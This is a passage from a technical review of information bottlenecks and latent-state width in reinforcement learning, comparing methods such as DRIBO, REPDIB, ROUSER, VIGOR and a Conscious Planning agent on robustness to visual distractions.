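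5. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the latent states at the same time.

DRIBO's divergence term compares the distributions that the two views give for the latent state. It is zero whenever these distributions match, however many bits the latent state carries, so it penalises only what differs between the views. In practice it is a consistency loss, unlike the information penalties of Igl and of Lu, which apply to every bit.

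The augmentation therefore determines what the encoder discards. On the lava grid, an augmentation that recoloured each cell at random would break the assumption behind the method, because the encoder would learn to ignore the difference between lava and floor. An augmentation can also change too little. Fan and Li expect DRIBO to be less effective with rotation, for example, because a rotated image still contains all the irrelevant detail.

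### Flower arranging in training, other videos at test

Fan and Li ran their main experiments on the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They trained with the plain backgrounds replaced by videos of people arranging flowers, and tested with many other kinds of video. DRIBO's returns were on average 25% higher than the second-best method's, and 51% higher in the best case.

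The other methods included CURL, which applies a contrastive loss to random crops of single observations, and PI-SAC, which has its own information bottleneck. Both could reach high scores in training but did much worse with the new videos. Like CURL, DRIBO used random crops as its only augmentation on these tasks, so the crops alone do not explain its advantage over CURL.

In the most relevant ablation, Fan and Li removed the divergence term and kept the encoder, crops and sequence length the same. Returns fell substantially with video backgrounds but hardly changed with plain ones, which is good evidence that the term helps the agent ignore backgrounds. Agents trained on sequences of 3, 6 or 16 frames did worse than those trained on sequences of 32.

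It is less clear why the divergence term works. Each crop keeps 84 by 84 pixels of a 100 by 100 image, so any two crops of a frame share at least 65% of their area. Most of the background video therefore appears in both views and counts as shared information under DRIBO's definition. Cropping may still change the encoding of fine background texture more than the encoding of the robot's pose, and the term would then penalise the texture more.

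Fan and Li also penalise the divergence between the encoder's output and a prediction made from the past alone. Like the penalty in RPC, this penalises detail that the agent could not have predicted, and a video contains plenty of such detail. This term is the part of DRIBO closest to a penalty on bits, but the ablation did not remove it, so its contribution is unknown.

On Procgen, DRIBO beat the augmentation method UCB-DrAC in 13 of the 16 games and IDAAC, which uses no augmentation, in nine. Averaged in the same way as the earlier Procgen results, DRIBO's test score is about 158% of PPO's, well above UCB-DrAC's and slightly below IDAAC's. (This again takes PPO's score on Dodgeball as 1.7.) DRIBO's recurrent encoder may account for part of its lead over UCB-DrAC.

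DRIBO did badly on Plunder, where a coloured label in the corner shows which ships to shoot. The label stays the same throughout an episode, so it does not help to distinguish the episode's frames, and the contrastive loss does little to make the encoder keep it. Fan and Li give the same explanation for Chaser and Dodgeball, where the walls do not move. In all three games, the encoder can therefore lose information that the agent needs.

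### Discrete codes in groups

In *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck*, Islam, Zang and colleagues (2023) restrict the latent state itself. Their method, REPDIB, adds two bottlenecks to an existing encoder. The first is a variational information penalty with a Gaussian prior. The second is vector quantisation, which cuts the resulting vector into G segments and replaces each with the nearest of L learned vectors. The rejoined segments form a vector of the original length that can take only Lᴳ values.

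Adding groups loosens the bottleneck. With 16 symbols per group, 4 groups can carry up to 16 bits and 32 groups up to 128. The effect of the number of groups varied between experiments.

| Experiment | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 8, 16, 32 | Better than the same agent without REPDIB |
| Robot control after training without rewards | Several settings | Mostly better than the baseline, typically with more groups |
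| Control from recorded data with changing background images | 4, 8, 16, 32 | Better than the same encoders without REPDIB |
| Two Atari games with added images | Several settings | 4 groups usually best |

Using fewer groups therefore gave no general advantage. The maze experiment tested new layouts and the second tested new tasks, so only the last two experiments concern irrelevant visual information.

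In the Atari experiments, Islam and colleagues placed a random photograph next to each game frame and kept the same photograph throughout an episode. They trained the encoder to infer the agent's action from the current observation and a later one, froze the encoder, and trained a policy on recorded games. The table shows mean scores over five runs, with 32 groups.

| Game | Without REPDIB | With REPDIB |
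|---|---|---|
| Pong | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| Qbert | 878.6 | 1,100.0 |
| Breakout | 19.8 | 41.8 |
| Seaquest | 915.2 | 1,058.4 |

Only the gain on Breakout is large compared with the variation between runs. On Qbert, the standard deviations were 745 and 898, several times the difference.

In robot control from recorded data, REPDIB improved performance when the backgrounds contained changing images or videos. Without them, it performed similarly to the baseline and did not always beat it. Islam and colleagues also tested REPDIB's information penalty and discrete codes separately and found that neither gave the full improvement alone, although both restrict the same latent state.

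The researchers also tested the latent state on data from a real robot arm. The arm moved at random between nine positions while a television played and coloured lights flashed nearby, and they collected 14,000 samples in six hours. They measured how well the latent state identified the arm's position, which takes about 3.2 bits, and how much it revealed about the background. The version of REPDIB that used both bottlenecks removed the most background information and still identified the position almost perfectly. No policy controlled the arm, so the experiment did not test the quality of decisions based on the latent state.

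Quantisation can also remove useful information. Islam and colleagues worked on a separate task, recognising human activities from video and wearable sensors. When they quantised the combined features of an existing model, HAMLET, its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell from 69.35% to 57.47%. When they quantised the features from each sensor first, and then the combination, the score returned to 69.39%.

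REPDIB provides the most direct evidence that limiting the number of bits in a representation can help with visual distractions, because it does not need paired views to define what is irrelevant. But the training data contained distractions of the same kind. The encoder's objective also favours ignoring them, because a photograph next to the game does not help predict the agent's action. The experiments therefore show better filtering of familiar kinds of distraction, but provide little evidence about how an agent would perform if it first encountered distractions at test time.

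### A bottleneck on the reward

Neither DRIBO nor REPDIB has to use the reward to decide what to keep. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Representations with Long-Term Information for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a latent state should capture the value of each action, since this is what the agent needs for long-term decisions. The true values are unknown during training, so their method, ROUSER, builds them up from rewards. It learns a code z for the immediate reward and a code Z for the value, related by

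Z(o,a) = z(o,a) + γ E[Z(o′,a′)]

where o′ and a′ are the next observation and action. On the lava grid, z only has to distinguish the move that reaches the goal from all other moves, which takes at most 1 bit. Adding up these codes over future steps lets Z reflect the distance to the goal. This addresses a problem that Rakelly and colleagues identified, that states with the same immediate reward can lead to different later rewards.

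The bottleneck acts on z. ROUSER minimises

I(O,A; z | R) − β I(z;R)

The first term is what z retains about the observation and action beyond what the reward R reveals, and the second is what it retains about the reward. To estimate them, a second network computes a code k from the reward alone. The loss then has the same form as DRIBO's, with the reward in place of the second view:

−I(z;k) + α D[p(z|o,a) ‖ p(k|r)]

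The background does not affect k, so matching z to k discourages z from encoding the background. This is closer to a true bottleneck than DRIBO's term, because the reward carries far less information than a second image would. However, the compressed codes are used only as training targets for a middle layer of the critic. The usual losses still train the actor and the critic, and nothing limits how much information reaches the actor.

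Yang and colleagues tested ROUSER on six robot tasks, changing either the background or the colours in each. The agents trained with two background videos and were tested on 30 unseen ones, or trained with weak colour changes and were tested on strong ones. ROUSER beat the other methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and visual change.

Adding ROUSER to two existing agents improved both in all 12 cases. One agent, DrQ-v2, shifts the image slightly at random, and the other, SRM, masks some of the image's spatial frequencies. ROUSER therefore improves on augmentation alone, but these comparisons do not separate the effect of the bottleneck from that of the value codes.

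In an ablation on a running task with unfamiliar colours, ROUSER earned less reward on average over three runs without the bottleneck loss. The ablation removed both the part of the loss that retains information about the reward and the part that discards the rest, so the lower reward could come from removing either.

Varying α changes only the part that discards information. Yang and colleagues tried three ranges of α on a pole-balancing task, again with three runs each, and tested four strengths of colour change. No range was best at every strength. The range that scored highest under the mildest change (683) scored lowest under the strongest (251, compared with 316 for the best range). Changing the width of the value codes made little difference on the running task.

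### Consistency without a bottleneck

In *VIGOR*, Park, Myung and colleagues (2026) seek the same robustness without restricting how much information the latent state carries. They build on TD-MPC2, an agent that plans at decision time with a model that predicts a sequence of latent states, each from the one before. An unfamiliar background can therefore distort the initial latent state, and the resulting errors can grow over the predicted sequence.

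VIGOR trains only on clean images, so augmentation has to supply all the variation. It shifts every image by a few pixels, then blends half of them with unrelated photographs. Two losses use the results:

- Dynamics consistency starts the model from the latent state of a shifted or blended image and predicts several steps ahead. At each step, it penalises the distance between the prediction and the latent state of the real next image, which has only been shifted.
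- Encoder stabilisation penalises the distance between the latent states of the blended and unblended versions of the same image.

Like DRIBO's divergence term, neither loss penalises information that stays the same across the versions. VIGOR differs in that it compares latent vectors directly and also compares predicted future states.

Park and colleagues tested seven kinds of change, including new colours, background videos, different lighting and small camera movements. The table gives mean returns on six Control Suite tasks and on four tasks from Robosuite, a simulator in which a robot arm handles objects.

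| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 777.6 | 131.8 |
| SRM | 752.0 | 91.8 |
| DreamerV3 | 635.3 | 64.3 |
| DrQ-v2 | 626.1 | 41.0 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599.1 | 40.2 |

VIGOR performed much better than TD-MPC2, but SRM, using stronger augmentation and no planning, came within about 3% of VIGOR on the Control Suite. The gap on Robosuite is 44%, but it shrinks to 16% when the average excludes the top and bottom quarters of the results, and the confidence intervals then overlap.

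For the ablations, Park and colleagues used two tasks from each benchmark.

| Version | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| Full VIGOR | 822.5 | 238.3 |
| Without encoder stabilisation | 770.2 | 211.0 |
| Without dynamics consistency | 734.3 | 111.1 |
| Small shifts only | 690.2 | 113.4 |
| Shifts, then blending, on every image | 516.0 | 188.6 |
| Blending on every image, no shifts | 399.4 | 148.6 |
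| Without either consistency loss | 626.5 | 79.2 |

Removing dynamics consistency lowers the score most on Robosuite, by more than half. With small shifts as the only augmentation, VIGOR keeps about a third of its gain over TD-MPC2 on the Control Suite and a fifth on Robosuite. Blending every image makes VIGOR score lower than plain TD-MPC2 on the Control Suite, probably because the agent then has no stable latent states to match.

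The scores in the last row of the table equal those of plain TD-MPC2 on the same tasks, so this version apparently lacks the augmentations as well as the losses. The ablations therefore do not show how well VIGOR's mixture of images would work without any consistency loss.

### Which differences to ignore

Park and colleagues conclude that VIGOR's robustness comes from consistency rather than the choice of augmentation. When they replaced the blended photographs with either SRM's frequency masking or a random filter that alters colours and textures, average results on three tasks were strong.

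Several augmentations can work, but the more detailed results show that the choice affects which changes the agent can handle. The version with the random filter did well when colours changed, but its score dropped sharply with background videos, which introduce new shapes. The random filter had trained the agent to ignore colour and texture, and the agent was robust mainly to changes of that kind.

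VIGOR's experiments do not compare the two approaches directly, because they include no method that the paper presents as an information bottleneck. SRM appears in both VIGOR's and ROUSER's experiments, but its results cannot be used to compare VIGOR with ROUSER, because both the training images and the tests differed. ROUSER's agents trained with weak colour changes or two background videos, while VIGOR's trained only on clean images.

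The closest substitute is DreamerV3, whose latent state includes discrete codes. It trains partly by reconstructing the image, which encourages the latent state to retain the background. When Park and colleagues added VIGOR's augmentations and consistency losses to DreamerV3, its mean return rose from 635.3 to 767.8 on the Control Suite and from 64.3 to 98.1 on Robosuite. Both versions used discrete codes, so the gain came from the additions, and the codes alone were not enough to make the agent robust.

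Park and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss in place of encoder stabilisation, and it did worse under most kinds of change. But according to the published formula, the test also changed the augmentation, because the contrastive version compared two slightly shifted images, while the original compared a shifted image with a blended one. The worse results therefore don't necessarily count against DRIBO and ROUSER, which both use contrastive losses.

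These experiments support training on varied images, with a loss that uses the variation, more than they support limiting the number of bits in the representation. VIGOR became robust without such a limit, and the term that helped DRIBO is a consistency loss. The REPDIB and ROUSER results suggest that compression can help further, but their agents had seen backgrounds or colours vary in training. None of the distraction experiments with DRIBO, REPDIB or ROUSER trained an agent on a single plain appearance and tested it on another, the case in which an information penalty has nothing to remove.

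Consistency losses have a similar limit. Park and colleagues tested VIGOR and other methods with a rotated camera, a change that none of the training augmentations imitated, and every method's performance dropped sharply.

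## How narrow can the latent vector be?

Information penalties and discrete codes limit the number of bits in a latent state. Limiting its width, the number of dimensions, is simpler because it needs no extra loss and has only one setting. Most experiments that vary the width measure how few dimensions an agent needs to do well on its training task. Few test whether a narrow latent state also helps in unfamiliar situations.

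### A fixed projection after a wide encoder

Todorov and Sabatelli ran the most systematic test of latent width. Their encoder turns each state into a vector z of D numbers, usually 256 or 512. A matrix B with D rows and k columns then reduces z to k numbers:

h = Bᵀz

The policy and value networks, called heads, receive only h. The columns of B are orthonormal, meaning each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The researchers draw B at random before training and never change it, so the encoder must learn to put useful information into the k directions that B keeps.

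Shrinking the encoder would reduce both its capacity to process the observation and the number of dimensions that reach the heads. Placing the projection after a wide encoder lets the researchers vary the number of dimensions without changing the encoder's capacity.

They prove two results about this design, both for an encoder with features φ(s). The first assumes that the optimal values are a linear function of these features, V\*(s) = Θφ(s). If the matrix Θ has rank r (r linearly independent rows), any k ≥ r is enough to represent the optimal values exactly.

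The other result concerns training. Let W be the encoder's last layer, so that h = BᵀWφ(s), and let A = BᵀW. A step of gradient descent with step size η changes A by

−η BᵀB ∇L = −η ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to A. The two sides are equal because BᵀB is the identity matrix when the columns are orthonormal. The network therefore learns exactly as if it had an ordinary trainable layer with k outputs.

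To show that orthogonality matters, Todorov and Sabatelli replaced B with a fixed matrix of standard normal random numbers. On Humanoid with k = 8, the features grew rapidly and returns fell. But the cause may be the matrix's scale rather than a lack of orthogonality. With D = 256, its columns are already nearly orthogonal, but each has a squared length of about 256, so every step changes A about 256 times as much as with the original B. Dividing the random matrix by 16 would have distinguished the two explanations.

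Letting training adjust B slightly improved returns on Humanoid at small k, but on the Atari game Phoenix it made training unstable at large k and could destroy performance.

### Thresholds by task

The researchers ran each setting ten times, using the hyperparameters that worked best for the agent without a bottleneck. The table shows one width that fell short of that agent's performance and one that matched it, so the threshold lies between them. The outputs column shows how many numbers the heads compute from h. In CartPole, Acrobot and Atari, this is one value per action. For the robots, simulated in Brax, it is one command per motor plus the value of the state.

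| Task | Encoder width | Outputs | Fell short at k | Matched at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 128 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | 128 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Atari: Double Dunk | 512 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Atari: Battle Zone | 512 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Atari: Name This Game | 512 | 6 | 8 | 64 |
| Atari: Phoenix | 512 | 8 | 8 | 128 |
| Atari: Q\*bert | 512 | 6 | 8 | 128 |
| Reacher (touch a target with an arm) | 256 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
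| HalfCheetah | 256 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Pusher (push an object to a target) | 256 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| Humanoid | 256 | 18 | 6 | 18 |

In MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, one to three dimensions were enough. Once the latent dimension k passed the threshold, returns levelled off near those of the agent without a bottleneck. On Reacher, moderate bottlenecks did slightly better than no bottleneck, while on some other tasks returns settled near the bottom of the baseline's confidence interval. An agent trained on ten robot-arm tasks at once did modestly better with k = 24 than without a projection.

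Plots of h show how so few dimensions can be enough. In Acrobot with k = 2, the states the agent visited lay along a thin band, and their estimated value changed smoothly along it. With k = 3, the states still lay close to a two-dimensional surface, and the small variation in the third direction was only weakly related to value.

Todorov and Sabatelli conclude that the width an agent needs depends far more on the environment than on the size of the encoder. Tenedini, Zamboni and colleagues (2025) make a similar conjecture about policy networks in *From Parameters to Behaviors*. They compressed the networks' parameters by up to five orders of magnitude while keeping most of the behaviours the networks could produce. They suggest that the number of dimensions needed to describe those behaviours depends on the environment's complexity, not on the network's size.

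The evidence for the claim about latent states is a test on Humanoid that fixed k at 8 and varied the width of the encoder's last layer. The learning curves largely overlapped, although an encoder with 1,024 outputs did slightly worse. This suggests that a wider encoder cannot make up for a narrow latent state. But k = 8 is less than half the value at which Humanoid matched the baseline (k = 18), and the test did not vary k at each encoder width, so it does not show that the threshold itself stays the same.

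### What sets the threshold

For all four robots, the width that fell short was smaller than the number of outputs, and the width that matched was at least equal to it. This is possibly because the encoder receives the whole state and can compute the motor commands and the value itself, so h only has to pass them on. In principle, a width equal to the number of outputs is then always enough. The thresholds may therefore reflect how many motors a robot has more than how complex its task is.

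The geometry of the reachable states offers another explanation. *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, these states form a surface with at most one more dimension than the action space. A later paper by the same researchers, *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (2025), proves a related result for the states reached by neural policies during training. For each of the four robots, the number of outputs is one more than the number of motors, so the measured thresholds fit both explanations.

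Neither explains the Atari results. Double Dunk needed far fewer dimensions than it has actions, perhaps because a good policy uses only a few of the actions. Q\*bert has six action values, and the rank r can't exceed the number of outputs, so the theory allows a width of 6. Yet agents with k = 8 fell short, probably because a suitable code was hard to learn.

This also weakens the link between the thresholds and the assumption of linearity. Todorov and Sabatelli take the success of small bottlenecks as indirect evidence that the optimal values are roughly linear in the learned features. But a sufficiently flexible encoder can satisfy this assumption in any task by making the optimal value one of its features.

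### Fitting a task and generalising from it

None of these experiments changed the task between training and test. They show that a few latent dimensions are enough for many tasks, but matching a wider vector's return on the training task is not evidence of transfer. The projection limits what the heads receive, but the encoder can still compute that input from any cue in the observation. An encoder that had only memorised the best moves for its training levels could pass them to the heads in a single dimension.

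*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests studying changes in appearance by comparing the latent vectors of familiar and altered images that share the same underlying state. If the altered vectors vary mainly along directions that were already prominent in training, the policy head has to extrapolate, but if new directions become prominent, the encoder is the limitation.

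A narrow projection leaves few dimensions unused. Todorov and Sabatelli found that their agents used most of the k dimensions, so any effect of an unfamiliar background would have to appear in dimensions that the heads already use to choose actions. That could make the agent less robust, unless the encoder had learned to ignore the background.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did test different widths under distribution shift in *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, but their latent vector describes the robot's dynamics instead of its current state. An encoder computes the vector from the last 50 states and actions, and the policy receives it along with the full current state. As in BCPO, training combines an information penalty with a contrastive loss.

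The table shows mean returns over five runs. The familiar test draws physical properties from the training range. The next two tests set joint damping to 0.3 or 2.2 times its normal value, both outside that range. The last test disables one motor partway through an episode and counts only the reward earned afterwards.

| Robot | Width | Familiar | Damping × 0.3 | Damping × 2.2 | Motor failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
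| Walker2d | 2 | 3,845 | 3,980 | 3,970 | 662 |
| Walker2d | 3 | **4,884** | 5,342 | 5,349 | 952 |
| Walker2d | 7 | 4,254 | 4,391 | 4,397 | 417 |
| Walker2d | 10 | 4,254 | 4,848 | 4,658 | **1,284** |
| Walker2d | 15 | 4,011 | **5,513** | **5,486** | 369 |
| Ant | 2 | 2,097 | 3,552 | 3,545 | **1,468** |
| Ant | 5 | 5,183 | **4,797** | 4,789 | 1,003 |
| Ant | 7 | 3,253 | 1,045 | 1,957 | 579 |
| Ant | 10 | 4,481 | 1,151 | 2,669 | 522 |
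| Ant | 15 | **5,247** | 3,251 | **5,343** | 682 |

On Ant, widths of 5 and 15 did about equally well under familiar dynamics, but width 5 was far better with low damping and width 15 was better with high damping. On Walker2d, the widest vector was among the worst under familiar dynamics but the best at both unfamiliar damping values. So performance in training poorly predicted which width would do best when the dynamics changed.

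Xu and colleagues recommend a width of 3 for Walker2d and 5 for Ant, as a compromise between enough capacity and a well-organised latent space. They do not report the variation between runs for this sweep, so some of the differences may be noise. The information penalty also restricted the vector. With the recommended settings, the penalty levelled off at about 1.3 on every robot. If that figure is in nats, the vector carried at most about 1.9 bits on average, far less than even two or three dimensions could hold.

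### Ten dimensions and 240 encoders

Latent vectors of the same width can also differ greatly in how well they transfer. Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, trained 240 encoders, each with ten latent dimensions, and 11,520 policies on top of them. The policies controlled a three-jointed robot finger that had to touch a cube or push it to a target.

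The encoders were variational autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct an image from a noisy latent vector, with a KL penalty like that of Alemi and Fischer. The training images varied in seven ways: the three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its rotation and its colour. The researchers then froze each encoder and trained policies on its output and the joint angles and speeds. Policies for pushing also received the target position.

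The encoders saw cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained with only four of them. This let the researchers separate three kinds of shift:

- In the mildest, the cube had one of the other four colours, so the image was familiar to the encoder but not to the policy.
- In a harder test, the colour was new to both. Some tests also replaced the cube with a sphere.
- In the hardest, policies trained entirely in simulation controlled the real robot. Even with a cube in a familiar colour, the camera images differed from anything the encoder had seen.

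Policies that did well in training tended to do well on inputs outside their own training distribution but within their encoder's. So did policies whose encoders reconstructed images accurately or made the cube's position easy to read from the latent vector. These measures did not reliably predict success on simulated colours that were new to the encoder.

A direct test of the encoder predicted success much better. The researchers trained a small network to predict the joint angles and the cube's properties from the latent vector, then measured its error on images with a similar shift. On the touching task, this score had a rank correlation of 0.8 to 0.9 with the reward on new simulated colours. The test needs only a few labelled images and about a thousandth of the computation required to train a policy for that task.

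Disentanglement, in which each latent dimension tracks one property such as colour, did not help by itself. It correlated weakly with success on the mildest shift, but the correlation disappeared when the researchers compared encoders whose latent vectors were equally informative. Adding noise to the images during encoder training improved transfer to new colours and to the real robot. Penalising the weights in the policy's first layer also made policies more robust to new colours, but it lowered their training reward somewhat, especially for pushing.

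Many policies coped with large changes. In simulation, every policy got within 5 cm of a sphere on average when the sphere had a familiar colour, and almost 70% did when its colour was new to the encoder as well.

On the real robot, the researchers first tested 960 policies with a red cube. Policies that had done well on new colours in simulation tended to do better, as did those whose encoders passed the direct test on real images. Accurate reconstruction of simulated images also correlated weakly with real success, although it had not predicted success on new simulated colours. The researchers then chose 50 policies with high scores on the direct test and gave them green and blue cubes. About 80% of this selected group placed the finger within 5 cm of the cube. For pushing, the paper shows successful episodes but gives no success rate.

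Every encoder in the study had ten dimensions, so the results cannot show whether a different width would have transferred better. The study also did not compare these encoders with ones trained together with the policy. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) made that comparison for agents that learn a world model. Most of the pretrained encoders did not generalise well across the paper's two groups of tasks, and even autoencoders trained on images from the task did worse than encoders learned from scratch.

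### A latent vector that encodes the task

In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) varied the width of a latent vector, z, from 32 to 1,024 dimensions, but z encodes the task, not the state. They trained one humanoid robot policy that can imitate movements, reach poses or maximise a reward chosen after training. The policy receives both z and the robot's recent observations directly. A narrow z therefore limits which tasks a user can specify but doesn't compress the observations.

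During training, the agent learns a set of features φ(s) and a good policy for every reward of the form φ(s)ᵀz. More dimensions allow a wider range of rewards. To turn a new reward function r into a prompt, the method uses a learned map B, unrelated to the projection matrix above, that converts states into vectors of the same width as z. It takes a sample of N states and computes

z = (1/N) Σ r(sᵢ) B(sᵢ)

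For a target pose, the prompt is simply B applied to that pose. The table shows the test results, averaged over two training runs.

| Width of z | Error when imitating movements | Error when reaching poses | Return on reward tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.396 | 1.687 | 213.8 |
| 64 | 1.246 | 1.314 | 240.4 |
| 128 | 1.051 | 1.083 | 264.0 |
| 256 | 0.981 | **0.967** | 273.1 |
| 384 | 0.927 | 0.970 | 291.0 |
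| 512 | 0.923 | 0.976 | **307.4** |
| 1,024 | **0.899** | 0.988 | 252.4 |

The narrowest prompt did worst on all three measures. The widest was the best for imitating movements and nearly the best for reaching poses, but its return on reward tasks was well below the peak, which came at a width of 512. These widths are far larger than those that sufficed for single robot tasks, as expected for a vector that has to distinguish many tasks.

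Li and colleagues suspected that the formula was bad at finding a good prompt in so large a space. To check, they kept the policy's parameters fixed and searched for better prompts on selected reward tasks, including some on which the widest model, with 1,024 dimensions, had done badly. The search tried many candidates and sampled new ones near the best. With the resulting prompts, the widest model matched or beat those with 32 and 256 dimensions, so its policy could already perform these tasks given a suitable prompt.

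## A planning agent that looks at a few objects: how it works

Most of the bottlenecks described so far limit the information that reaches the policy. The planning agent of Zhao and colleagues instead keeps a wide latent state and limits how much of it each prediction can use. They named the agent Conscious Planning (CP), after the theories of human attention that inspired it.

### A few things in mind at a time

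Dehaene, Lau and Kouider, in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* (2017), separate two functions that people call consciousness. C1 selects a piece of information and makes it available to the whole system, so that a driver who notices the fuel light can talk about it, remember it and act on it. C2 monitors the system's own thinking. In their account, specialised processors in the brain work in parallel without awareness, and C1 depends on a shared workspace that admits one item at a time. Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), still describe this workspace as a bottleneck and say that human working memory typically has three or four slots.

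In *The Consciousness Prior*, Bengio (2017) turned the idea into a proposal for machine learning. An encoder computes a large representation of everything the agent currently knows, and attention picks a few elements of it to form a much smaller "conscious state". Each prediction then involves only a few variables. In Bengio's example of a pile of blocks about to fall, it can be easy to predict whether the pile will fall off the table even though it is very hard to predict where every block will land.

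Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, explain why looking at only a few objects might help outside the training distribution. They assume that stable mechanisms govern the world, that each involves few variables, and that a change of situation usually affects only a small part of the whole. A model made of small pieces, each using a few variables, could then reuse every piece that the change doesn't affect.

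The CP agent implements only part of the psychological theory. In the brain's workspace, the selected item becomes available to every processor, but the CP agent sends its selected vectors only to the model that predicts transitions. Zhao also does not claim to understand the exact mechanisms of consciousness in the brain. The theory therefore motivates the design but is not evidence that it will generalise.

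### From 64 cells to 64 vectors

On the lava grid, the agent observes three integers for each cell, which encode what the cell contains and its status. The encoder turns each integer into a learned vector and averages the three vectors to get 24 features. It then appends 8 numbers that encode the cell's position. These start as the cell's horizontal and vertical coordinates measured from each of the four corners, and training can adjust them. The position codes collapsed without this starting point. The latent state is a set of 64 vectors with 32 numbers each, or 2,048 numbers.

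At this stage, each vector describes only its own cell. If every vector already described the whole level, selecting a few of them would not exclude any information.

Keeping the position separate from the features solves a problem in training the model. The agent has to compare the predicted next state with the real one, but both are unordered sets, so it is unclear which predicted vector corresponds to which observed one. Common methods match each vector with a similar one in the other set, but they need a lot of computation and can settle on poor solutions. Matching by features alone would also miss serious errors. If the model put the agent in the wrong cell, the predicted set could still contain one agent, one goal and the correct number of lava cells, and the measured error would then be zero.

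The CP agent's model copies every position part from its input to its output. The loss can then compare each predicted vector with the observed vector that has the same position part, so any difference lies in the features. When the agent moves forward, the features of the cell it leaves change from "agent" to "floor", and those of the cell it enters change from "floor" to "agent", but every vector keeps its position.

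Bengio had suggested giving each variable a "name", separate from its value, for a similar reason. If the two are mixed, a badly wrong prediction may be hard to match with the later observation, even though the model could learn most from this kind of error.

Fixed position parts work here because the cells don't move, whereas a slot that tracks a moving object across a series of images has no fixed position to use as a label.

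Absolute positions also make it easier for the agent to memorise a level. Zhao and colleagues suggest using fixed coordinates and adding the same random shift to all of them each time the agent encodes a level. Their standard agent uses the trainable position codes instead.

### Predicting the effect of one move

Suppose the agent faces a lava cell and considers moving forward. The model predicts the result in four steps:

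1. **Selection.** A set of k learned query vectors, together with a code for the action, scores all 64 cells and returns k vectors. This is the bottleneck set c, and k is 8 in the main version.
2. **Dynamics.** A transformer layer lets the vectors in c exchange information through attention. It then updates each of them with a small network that also receives the action. The result is ĉ, the predicted bottleneck set after the move.
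3. **Reward and termination.** Another network reads c, ĉ and the action, and predicts the reward and whether the episode ends. Here it should predict no reward and the end of the episode.
4. **Writing back.** Each of the 64 cells queries ĉ and uses the answer to update its features. This attention step leaves out the usual normalisation, so a cell can give every vector in ĉ a weight of zero if the move does not affect it.

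Two precautions stop information from bypassing the selection. The 64 cells do not exchange information before the selector mixes their vectors, since otherwise each vector would describe a blend of all the cells. They do not exchange information during write-back either, so one cell can affect another only through the predicted bottleneck set.

The selection depends on the action as well as the state, so the bottleneck set can differ for each move on the same level. Zhao and colleagues show three examples from an agent with k = 2 on shifted levels. Before a forward move, the selection included the lava cell in front of the agent. Before a left turn, it included the agent's own cell but also the goal, which has no effect on a turn. Before a right turn, it included the goal and a lava cell to the agent's right. These examples are only illustrations, and each shows only the part of the selector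 that covered the most relevant cells.

Some irrelevant choices are unavoidable, because the selector always fills its k places, even when one cell would be enough.

### Between soft and hard selection

Each query returns a weighted mixture of k cells, so describing the agent as picking eight of 64 cells is a simplification. The queries use top-k attention, which Zhao calls semi-hard attention. For example, with k = 2, weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on four cells become 0.57, 0.43, 0 and 0.

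Different queries can choose different cells, so the bottleneck set can draw on anywhere from k to k² cells, as Zhao notes. That is at most four cells with k = 2, but up to 64, the entire grid, with k = 8. The selector also has several attention heads, which are parallel copies with their own weights, and each head makes its own choices. So with k = 8, the design strictly limits only the number of vectors that the dynamics network receives. A prediction can still draw on more than eight cells, and the agent has to learn to concentrate on the relevant ones.

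Zhao and colleagues first tried a fully hard selection, in which the network generated a binary mask and the model used only the cells it selected. They trained it with Gumbel subset selection, a technique for learning discrete choices, but it failed. The selector can't learn which cells to pick until the model has learned the dynamics, which requires the selector to pick the right cells often enough.

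This problem can be serious at the start of training. A random choice of 8 cells out of 64 includes both of the cells that matter for a forward move only 1.4% of the time. Otherwise, the model lacks an input it needs to learn the rule, and its errors give little information about which cells would have been better.

Semi-hard attention lets gradient descent train selection and prediction together. If giving more weight to one of the chosen cells would improve the prediction, gradient descent can increase that weight directly. A cell with zero weight contributes nothing to the prediction, but its score can still rise because all cells share the parameters that compute the scores. The queries also cover more cells, which probably helps. If eight queries each chose eight cells at random, together they would include both relevant cells about 43% of the time.

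Ordinary soft attention would also avoid the problem, but irrelevant cells would always have some influence. Zhao and colleagues argue that this can make it harder for the network to learn to separate the objects.

### What the selection saves

A transformer that predicts the next state without selection compares every cell with every other cell, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to |s|²d, where |s| is the number of objects in the state and d is the length of each vector. With selection, the 64 cells interact only with the bottleneck set, and the computation grows in proportion to |s||c|d, where |c| is the number of vectors in that set.

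| Grid | Without selection | With 8 vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 by 8 (64 cells) | 64² × 32 = 131,072 | 64 × 8 × 32 = 16,384 | 8 |
| 10 by 10 (100 cells) | 100² × 32 = 320,000 | 100 × 8 × 32 = 25,600 | 12.5 |

These figures leave out constant factors and cover only the transition model. The network that estimates values still compares all pairs of cells in three transformer layers. Since the agent also evaluates each new state it simulates, most of the attention computation in a simulated step remains.

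### Training the state and the model together

The agent learns from individual transitions that it has experienced and stored. Four losses train the encoder, the value estimator and the transition model at the same time:

L = L_TD + L_dyn + L_r + L_ω

| Loss | What it penalises |
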